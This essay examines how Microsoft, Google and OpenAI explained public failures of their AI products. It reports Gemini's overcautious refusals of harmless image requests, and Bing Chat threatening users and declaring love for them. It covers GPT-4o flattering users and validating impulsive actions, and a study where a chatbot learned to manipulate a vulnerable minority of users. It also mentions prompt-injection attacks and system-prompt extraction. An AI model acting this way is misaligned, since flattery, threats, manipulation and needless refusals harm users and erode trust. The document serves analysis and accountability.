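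Mirroring doesn't explain these cases well either. Von Hagen's question was friendly. The *Avatar* tester argued only after the chatbot had insisted on the wrong year. Roose had asked some dark questions, which may account for the dark answers, but he was not flirting with the chatbot. His interviewer at The Ringer called the romance "unilaterally romantic".

Von Hagen's case points to search results as a different trigger. Bing Chat could look up the person it was talking to and read what he had written about it. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists a February 14 headline in which Ars Technica wrote that the chatbot "loses its mind" when someone feeds it one of the site's articles. That article was about a prompt injection attack, in which a user gives the model text that overrides its instructions. A single search could therefore give the model hostile or embarrassing material about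 Bing Chat on the first turn, and clearing the conversation would not prevent it. Microsoft did not mention this in its post.

Millions of people had been using ChatGPT since November 2022, many of them in long conversations and many trying to provoke it, and it was not known for threatening them. This is the adding form of the counterfactual test, since long sessions in another system did not produce the behavior. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT then ran on an older model and couldn't search the web, but it still suggests that session length was at most one of several conditions that had to be present together.

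Microsoft could have settled much of this from its own logs by calculating what share of conversations turned hostile at each length, but it published only the lengths. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so as many as one in ten had 15 or more, which is not rare. Even the hostility figures would have needed careful interpretation, because people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, and people it had just insulted, had a reason to keep typing.

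### Five turns, then thirty

On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start again. The company said most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Many users wanted the longer chats back, and Microsoft relaxed the limit in steps. It raised the limit to six turns within days (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), to eight by March 4, and to ten on March 8 (Neowin, 2023). It later raised the limit to 15, and then on June 1 to 30 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023), which allowed conversations twice as long as the ones it had blamed in February.

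Imposing the limits and then gradually relaxing them was not a clean test of whether long sessions caused the misbehavior, because Microsoft changed other things at the same time. Fortune noticed in February that Bing Chat had also started to decline some questions politely. If someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Microsoft said it was changing the product daily. So if the chatbot behaved well at 30 turns, the reason might be the refusals, a new system prompt or further training. Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" when he announced the limit of ten, but gave no specifics.

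Microsoft has not reported a cleaner test, which would have involved asking the launch-week version Roose's questions at the start of a fresh session and again after 50 routine exchanges about recipes. Session length would have been the cause if only the second round had produced threats and declarations of love, whereas the questions alone would have been enough if both rounds had.

The five-turn limit was a sensible emergency measure whatever the cause of the misbehavior. It was quick to introduce and made a repeat of Roose's long conversation impossible, though it could not have prevented von Hagen's exchange with Bing.

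### Guesses about the training

In its post, Microsoft didn't describe how the model had been trained or name it. A month later, the company identified it as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Microsoft had an innocent reason to withhold the name, since OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 14. But the omissions left outsiders to guess at the most important part of the explanation.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made an early attempt to explain the outbursts. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), he collected examples and wrote that he was surprised "at how bad the fine-tuning done by Microsoft/OpenAI appears to be", since many of the failures seemed new or worse compared with ChatGPT. He didn't know why, but his "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat used a larger model, and that this kind of behavior is harder to train out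 of larger models. A paper he had co-written offered some evidence for this.

People who replied to the post proposed less alarming explanations. One was that Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, without the reinforcement learning from human ratings that had made ChatGPT mild. Others suspected that Microsoft had deliberately trained the chatbot to have a livelier personality and misjudged the result, or that the system prompt told the chatbot to resist manipulation and it mistook ordinary disagreement for an attack. They were all inferring from screenshots, without access to the model.

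Some of the commenters also objected to the word "misaligned". They argued that a language model that produces a threat may only be continuing a story about an angry machine, and that the threat is poor evidence of a plan to carry it out. That is a good reason not to read Bing Chat's threats as intentions. But a system can be misaligned, in the sense of acting against what its developer wants, without having a plan. Microsoft clearly did not want its search engine to threaten customers, even if it was only continuing a story.

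Later events suggest that model size alone does not explain the behavior. In March 2023, OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT did not become notorious for threatening people. Bing Chat and ChatGPT now used the same family of model, so the difference more likely came from the training, the instructions or the search results. The comparison is not controlled, because OpenAI had spent additional months training its version, but that extra training is itself one of the suspected causes. A weaker version of Hubinger's hypothesis could still be true, in which a larger model needs more of that training before it is fit to release.

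If the training was at fault, long sessions only revealed the problem. Fixing it would have required more training before launch, which would have delayed the release.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft defended the launch by arguing that it could not have found the problem on its own. It wrote in a follow-up post that its internal tests would not normally turn up such "long and intricate chat sessions", and that finding them was the purpose of the preview. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Mehdi had made the same case to Axios: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab".

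A tester could have found this behavior with two hours and some personal questions, though nobody can try every conversation in advance. Microsoft also had automated tests. Its April account describes software that simulates a user's conversations with Bing, which GPT-4 then checks for harmful content. Some version of these measurements existed before the launch, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited "bespoke measurement pipelines" as part of the preparation. The measures that Microsoft lists cover attempts to bypass the safeguards, harmful content and unsupported claims, so a reply that is only spiteful or declares love for the user could pass all three.

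Members of the public had already found the problem during an earlier trial. On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. In *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, Mollman (2023) reports that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

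Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but their date makes a hoax unlikely. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), Willison pointed out that Gupta posted the replies a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that they contain the same arguing and insults that testers encountered in February. A hoaxer would have had to predict both the code name and the style. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

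Microsoft employees had a chance to notice the bot's misbehavior. Another forum user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor, but the customer service representative who replied couldn't tell which product the user meant. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted in February that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some.

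The dated complaint, which comes from outside Microsoft's account, shows that the company had the information before the launch. It doesn't show that the people who approved the launch or wrote the first-week post had read it, and Parakhin's mistake suggests that they hadn't. Microsoft missed an easy check, since someone only had to read the forum posts about a product on trial and pass them on.

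### OpenAI's warning and the safety board

A more serious charge came in June 2023, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without training it further, and that Microsoft had gone ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called the warning prescient. If the report is right, Microsoft's first-week post left out a warning that bore directly on the cause. The warning would also support unfinished training over long sessions as the explanation. But the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and people at OpenAI had an interest in letting Microsoft take the blame.

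The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new version contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. His account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, was based on what others had told him.

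Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said the company first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Elsewhere, Microsoft has dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and said that it applied them to GPT-4. The two statements can both be true if the companies set up the process before the board took its final form, but neither includes the date of an approval.

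Microsoft later contradicted Shaw's denial about the model. It confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker. The investigation also found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had proceeded without the board's clearance. The confirmation supports Kokotajlo on the point Microsoft had most flatly denied, which makes the rest of his account more credible but does not prove it.

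It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. In February 2023, Microsoft described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had been testing in India since late 2020. If Gupta's chatbot ran on GPT-4, Microsoft had a complaint about essentially the same system eleven weeks before launch. If it ran on an older model, then two models had behaved in the same peculiar way under the same name, and the hostility most likely came from something they shared, such as Microsoft's instructions or its training dialogues.

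## 2024: Google explains its image generator and its search answers

In February 2024, Google explained why its chatbot Gemini had drawn Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, and blamed its own tuning. In May, it explained why Google Search had given a serious answer to a question about eating rocks and had suggested putting glue on pizza. The May explanation was mostly about gaps in web content, strange questions and forged screenshots.

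### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini (formerly Bard) in early February 2024. Users soon noticed that it often gave historical figures the wrong race or sex. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) mentions images of Black Founding Fathers and a female pope. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people, which Elon Musk and other critics took as proof of an anti-white bias. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

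Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, published an explanation the next day. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all of one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests.

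Raghavan apologized and did not blame users, who had not needed to trick Gemini to get the wrong pictures. He attributed the pictures to something Google had done on purpose. Microsoft had not given that kind of explanation in either of its posts about its chatbots.

### How an instruction about variety produces the error

Google had a real problem to correct, because image generators learn from collections of pictures in which some groups are much more common than others. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan cites a study in which OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". OpenAI responded by having its software add words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' prompts, a technique now known as prompt transformation.

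Google probably used the same technique. The Guardian's *'We definitely messed up'* (2024) explains that Gemini pairs a language model with an image generator, and that the language model expands the user's short request into a detailed description. Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, got Gemini to print what looked like its instructions for this step, including one to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities terms if I forgot to do so".

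Suppose a user types "a German soldier in 1943". The language model receives this request together with the instruction. The request doesn't specify a gender or an ethnicity, because the user thought the army and the year made them obvious. The model responds as if the user had left them out by mistake and writes several descriptions, perhaps one of a Black man and one of an Asian woman in German uniform. The image generator then draws what they describe.

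The instruction works only if people who don't specify an ethnicity don't mind which one they get. That is usually true when they ask for "someone walking a dog", but not when they ask for a soldier in a particular army. OpenAI's version applied when a prompt did not specify race or gender, "like 'firefighter'", according to the announcement quoted in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Read literally, that rule would also have applied to a prompt for the soldier, so a developer needs a separate exception for history.

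The leaked text may not be genuine, since a language model can invent instructions when asked to reveal them. But Maginative reports that another user, Peter Gostev, published a way to extract the prompt about two weeks before the pause and also saw Gemini adding ethnicities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, conceded that Google had applied a "well-intended" feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. The leaked text, Gostev's findings and Hassabis's statement all fit Raghavan's first cause.

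Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean a sentence in a prompt or additional training. If it was a sentence, Google could have tested its effect within an hour by deleting it, requesting the soldier image a hundred more times and counting the results. Google has not reported such a test, and outsiders could not run one after the pause.

The instruction could have led to such extreme results if the model followed it literally, although The Guardian argues that a request for diversity shouldn't do so and that the instruction is only a partial explanation. It explains the refusals less well, since filling in missing ethnicities doesn't require rejecting a prompt that already names one. Raghavan's second cause, that the model was too cautious, does explain the refusals, but he didn't say what made it so cautious or whether this happened before or after the launch.

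The refusals extended well beyond race. On the day of Raghavan's post, AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* found that Gemini would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. This supports Raghavan's claim that the caution was a separate fault and makes a specific policy against white people less likely.

### Rocks, glue and data voids

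Raghavan warned that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and recommended Google Search instead, "where separate systems surface fresh, high-quality information". Less than three months later, in May 2024, Google put answers from a Gemini model, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results for everyone in the United States. The feature had begun in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment, according to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews*. Within days of the US launch, people were sharing absurd answers.

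Liz Reid, the head of Search, responded on May 30 in Google's *AI Overviews* post. She explained that the feature doesn't answer from the model's training alone. The search engine finds relevant pages, and the model writes a summary with links to them. For this reason, she wrote, AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language models might. She attributed most errors to misinterpreting the question, misinterpreting the wording of a page or having little good information to draw on.

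Reid called the last of these a "data void", a topic on which little high-quality content exists. Her example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google this before, and few people had written about it seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece about it on its website. The search engine found that page, and the model summarized it as though it were serious.

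An ordinary list of links might have included the same page, but readers would have seen the headline and publisher before judging it. The summary removed most of those clues. A data void therefore does harm only when a system answers anyway. The bad answer would probably not have appeared if geologists had written seriously about eating rocks or if Google had shown no overview for that question, and Google controlled only whether to show the overview.

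A data void is a less likely explanation for the glue answer, since many cooks have presumably written about cheese sliding off pizza. Reid put it in a separate group of errors that came from "sarcastic or troll-y content" on discussion forums. If better advice was available, the fault lay in how Google's system chose among its sources.

Reid also pointed to people outside the company. Some had typed nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", which recalls Microsoft's complaint about Tay's hostile users. Others had forged screenshots. Reid said that the supposed overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared", a specific denial that one genuine screenshot could have disproved. Google had good reason to object to the forgeries, which made the feature look more dangerous than it was. Her advice to check a screenshot by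 repeating the search was less helpful, because Google was already removing bad answers and can give different overviews for the same query seconds apart.

Google's fixes focused on its own system much more than its explanation had. Reid reported more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire, and limits on forum posts and other user-generated content where it might mislead. Google would also show fewer overviews for questions where they had not proved helpful, and it tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. With these changes, Google implicitly conceded that the system had answered too readily and relied too uncritically on what it found.

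### What "one in every 7 million" counts

The only error rate in Reid's post was for content policy violations, which Google had found in fewer than one in 7 million of the different queries that produced an overview. Google defined a violation as information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so a wrong date or an invented award would not normally count.

The figure also covers only the violations that Google found, partly through outside reports. It counts unique queries rather than people, so a dangerous answer to a very popular question would presumably count once. It could leave out harmless errors. If AI Overviews answered 7 million different questions and got a tenth of them harmlessly wrong, Google could find no violations among those 700,000 errors. Reid said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages that Google already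 displayed above its results, but she gave no accuracy figure for either.

Outsiders have since measured the errors. In a test that the company Oumi ran for The New York Times, AI Overviews answered 85% of 4,326 factual questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches (article reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches instead and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, which is hard to reconcile with Reid's remark about hallucination. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that on harder medical questions, overviews earned only 38.2% of the points available under physicians' grading criteria.

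### Testing and the decision to release

Google's two posts cover the first two layers of cause fairly well and the last two not at all.

| Layer | Gemini's pictures of people | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ordinary requests for historical figures | Mostly unusual questions, some of them meant to provoke mistakes |
| Susceptibility | Tuning for variety without an exception for history, and an overcautious model | A system that took jokes for advice and answered when good pages were scarce |
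| Missed check | No account of testing before launch | A list of tests, but no reason why they missed these errors |
| Release decision | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Incentive | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again, but he didn't say how much Google had done before the original release. Four days after the post, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that Gemini's biased responses were "completely unacceptable". According to Michigan Public, he promised better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. On March 2, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said at a hackathon that the image problem was "mostly due to just not thorough testing".

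Brin's remark was informal, but it went against Google's interest, which makes it good evidence that the company missed a check. A tester could easily have done the check by asking for pictures of popes, Vikings and US senators from the 1800s and looking at the results.

Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarizes a WIRED investigation in which a former employee described tests of an early, uncensored version of the image generator. In those tests, the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. The testers apparently asked for more time and urged the product team to block all pictures of people.

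The testers were worried about racist stereotypes, nearly the opposite of what happened, so their warning doesn't show that anyone foresaw images of Black Nazis. Their advice would still have prevented those images, and Google followed it three weeks after the launch. If the account is accurate, Raghavan left out a warning that was relevant to the release decision. He may not have known about the warning, and no dated document has confirmed that it was given.

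Reid said Google had tested the system with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a portion of search traffic. A sample of typical queries is unlikely to include a question that practically nobody asks, so the system could have done well on it and still failed on the question about eating rocks. Red-teaming is meant to find such failures, but Reid gave no details of what the testers had tried. She added that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", much as Microsoft had argued about Bing Chat.

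By then, though, Google had been running the opt-in experiment for a year. Reid did not say whether its users had run into similar errors, and she did not explain the pace of the expansion. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reports that Google planned to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week. Google could have started with the narrower range of questions that it adopted after the outcry. Explaining why it didn't would have given little help to anyone trying to abuse the feature.

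Competition with OpenAI is the usual explanation for the hurry. In 2022, Google's researchers had declined to release a public demo of Imagen, an earlier version of the model behind Gemini's pictures, partly because of concerns about bias. AP notes that the pressure to release such products grew after ChatGPT appeared. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told The Guardian that Google seemed to have released Gemini before fully testing it because it was competing with OpenAI. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI and was also judging from outside Google, said in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that the staff responsible "probably weren't given resources" to do the work properly in the time they had.

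The testimony from inside Google about commercial pressure is mainly about Bard, which Google released in 2023. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told WIRED that Google had given her 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. WIRED also reported that Google overruled people who wanted to delay the launch. Google replied that no team with a say in approving or blocking the launch had recommended against it. Hsiao's account and WIRED's reporting make commercial pressure a plausible factor in the release of the image generator a year later. The evidence that it affected AI Overviews is weaker, since it consists of the same general rivalry and includes no testimony about that launch.

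## April and May 2025: OpenAI traces ChatGPT's flattery to its reward signals

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users. About 500 million people were using it every week. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reported that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and praised her "great instincts". OpenAI later wrote that the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

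OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The official release note, which BGR reprinted, mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Staff monitored early usage, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they rewrote the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday, April 28, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

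### From "short-term feedback" to several combined changes

On April 29, OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wrote that in adjusting the model's default personality, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it said, the model had drifted toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison called the post "relatively thin". It did not specify what OpenAI had changed in training, or by how much.

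On May 2, OpenAI published the longer account, which now attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The update included candidate improvements meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

OpenAI's main example of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI also said that memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence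 of a broad effect.

The two explanations are compatible, because a thumbs-up is short-term feedback that people usually give before they have acted on the advice. But the explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem was relying on short-term feedback, OpenAI needs ratings that reflect how users feel weeks later. Even a useful new signal can do harm, though, if the problem was that adding it weakened an old one.

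The posts also differ on whether the use of ratings was new. On April 29, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how it teaches its models, but on May 2 it described them as an additional signal introduced in this update. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, read the account the same way and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples, but it did not explain the difference.

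Some later summaries omitted OpenAI's hedges. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states as fact that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics". OpenAI had written only that it added a reward signal and that it believed the combined changes had weakened another.

### How a new signal can tip the balance

In a hypothetical example, a user shows ChatGPT a plan for a business that would lose money on every sale. ChatGPT could honestly point this out or flatter the user by calling the plan visionary. Using invented scores, the primary signal gives the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on user ratings gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.95.

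If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are:

- honest answer: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.95*w* = 0.5 + 0.45*w*

The totals are equal when 0.95*w* = 0.4, so the flattering answer wins once ratings carry more than about 42% of the weight.

| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
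|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 42% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.4 higher than the flattering one in every row. It still distinguishes them as well as before, but it no longer makes up most of the total reward.

The same arithmetic can explain how changes that pass their tests separately might fail together. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and OpenAI adds ratings with a weight of 0.5. Ratings then make up a third of the total weight, and the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.73 to 0.65. A second new signal that has the same weight and favors flattery just as much would be equally harmless alone. With both added, the new signals make up half the total weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.65. This only partly fits OpenAI's suspicion about combined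 changes, because the company did not describe memory or fresher data as reward signals. Those would have to contribute in some other way.

A slightly higher score can have a large effect because training repeatedly favors the higher-scoring answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect mathematically. In its idealized model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*β* × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A larger *β* makes training favor higher-scoring answers more strongly.

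Suppose the model starts by giving the flattering answer 20% of the time, and ratings carry half the weight, so that the flattering answer's reward is 0.075 higher than the other answer's. Training with *β* at 10 raises the share of flattering answers to 35%, and training with *β* at 40 raises it to 83%. If ratings carry only 20% of the weight, the flattering answer's reward is 0.21 lower, and training with *β* at 10 cuts its share to 3%. A strong primary signal can hold sycophancy in check in this sense, because the same training makes flattery more or less common depending on which answer has the higher reward.

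### Whether raters reward agreement

The mechanism works only if people rate agreeable answers more highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers. A person had already picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the person's choice from those features. The model predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen.

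Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%, and raters also favored truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the user's mistake, each the best of 4,096 attempts. To score the answers, they used a preference model, a program that Anthropic had trained partly on human choices. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the sycophantic answer when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

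Optimizing against this preference model sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes when Anthropic used the preference model in its reinforcement learning. But when the researchers took another model and picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. A bias in the scores is therefore not enough to predict how training on them will change a model's behavior.

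Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in publicly available reward models. They wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger pools made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

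The human raters in the misconceptions test judged answers to other people's questions, whereas ChatGPT users rate answers to their own, which may be about their poems or marriages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this strengthens the bias, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will prefer the answer that confirms it. They have not tested this, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies of live conversations in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers, even when those answers affected their decisions.

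### Training on users' reactions

Two groups have tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. They had other language models play the users and rate its replies, then trained it on the good and bad ratings over several rounds.

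In one setting, the simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist and approved when it supported a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage such wishes. The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward this behavior. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from cues in their background, encouraged them, and gave everyone else proper advice. Mixing in safety examples did little to stop this behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

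This is strong evidence about how training on bad ratings affects a model, but not about how often real users give such ratings, because the researchers chose what their simulated users would like. The 2% result makes that weakness less important, because some users who liked harmful answers could have received them even if OpenAI did not have millions of such users.

Meta has come closest to running the experiment needed to test OpenAI's explanation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed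 at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on "Love" | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same, which is the dilution OpenAI described. The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the version that gave hearts the most weight started ending conversations too soon. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn.

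This applies the adding form of the counterfactual test to a live product. It supports OpenAI's claim that a signal from users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality at the expense of its other goals. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with false statements or praised bad ideas. They also used a different model and a heart button instead of a thumb, so pleasing users did not mean quite the same thing.

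Another team, building chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, found a problem with the thumbs-up ratings themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users typically clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and pleasantries are common. The team linked this to the sycophancy OpenAI had reported. It judged models that predict these ratings unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. The team knew of OpenAI's explanation, so its interpretation is not independent, but it observed the pattern in its own users.

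### Sycophancy from other stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates the common view that sycophancy comes from preference training, in which a model learns from choices between answers. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies that developers had published after each stage of training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

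Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of fine-tuning on example answers. In a test of how far a model protects the user's self-image, one of the models, OLMo 3, rose from 53% to 84% during this fine-tuning, and preference training added four points.

Where sycophancy originates in training also depends on its kind. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. Even the base models were influenced by a wrong answer suggested in the question. But they largely kept their own answer when the user objected without giving a reason, while every version with further training gave in more often.

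These studies examine where sycophancy comes from in general, while OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o flattered people more than the previous version. Preference training could contribute little to sycophancy in most models and still have caused the increase in GPT-4o, particularly if OpenAI had just added a signal based on users' ratings. The open models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

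Yang and colleagues' results, however, suggest fine-tuning as another possible cause. Each of OpenAI's updates involves new fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuning examples in the April update were more effusive than the old ones, they could have made the model more flattering even without the ratings. OpenAI listed "fresher data" among the changes but did not say what was in it or at which stage it was used.

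### What OpenAI would have to publish

The research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. Raters somewhat favor agreement, training can amplify that preference, and Meta changed a chatbot's personality by giving more weight to users' reactions. But none of these experiments used GPT-4o, OpenAI's reward signals or the data in the April update, and the rollback undid every change together, so it couldn't show which one caused the flattery.

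The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. According to Goldman, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. He said the old version instructed ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe" and the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the text is genuine, OpenAI had been asking the model to mirror users while also training it on their approval, and each could have made the other's effect worse.

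Outsiders had little chance to investigate. Neowin reported on April 25 that developers could not yet use the update in their own software, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* states that one of OpenAI's developer services always pointed to the latest ChatGPT model. Any developers who did have access had it for only a few days, and they could not have retrained the model without the new signal.

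OpenAI may already have had much of what it needed. By its own description, staff test many adjustments independently before combining them into one model. They could have run the same sycophancy test on five versions:

- the GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the rollback
- the update as released
- the old model with only the ratings signal added
- the update with only the ratings signal removed
- the old model with each of the other changes added separately

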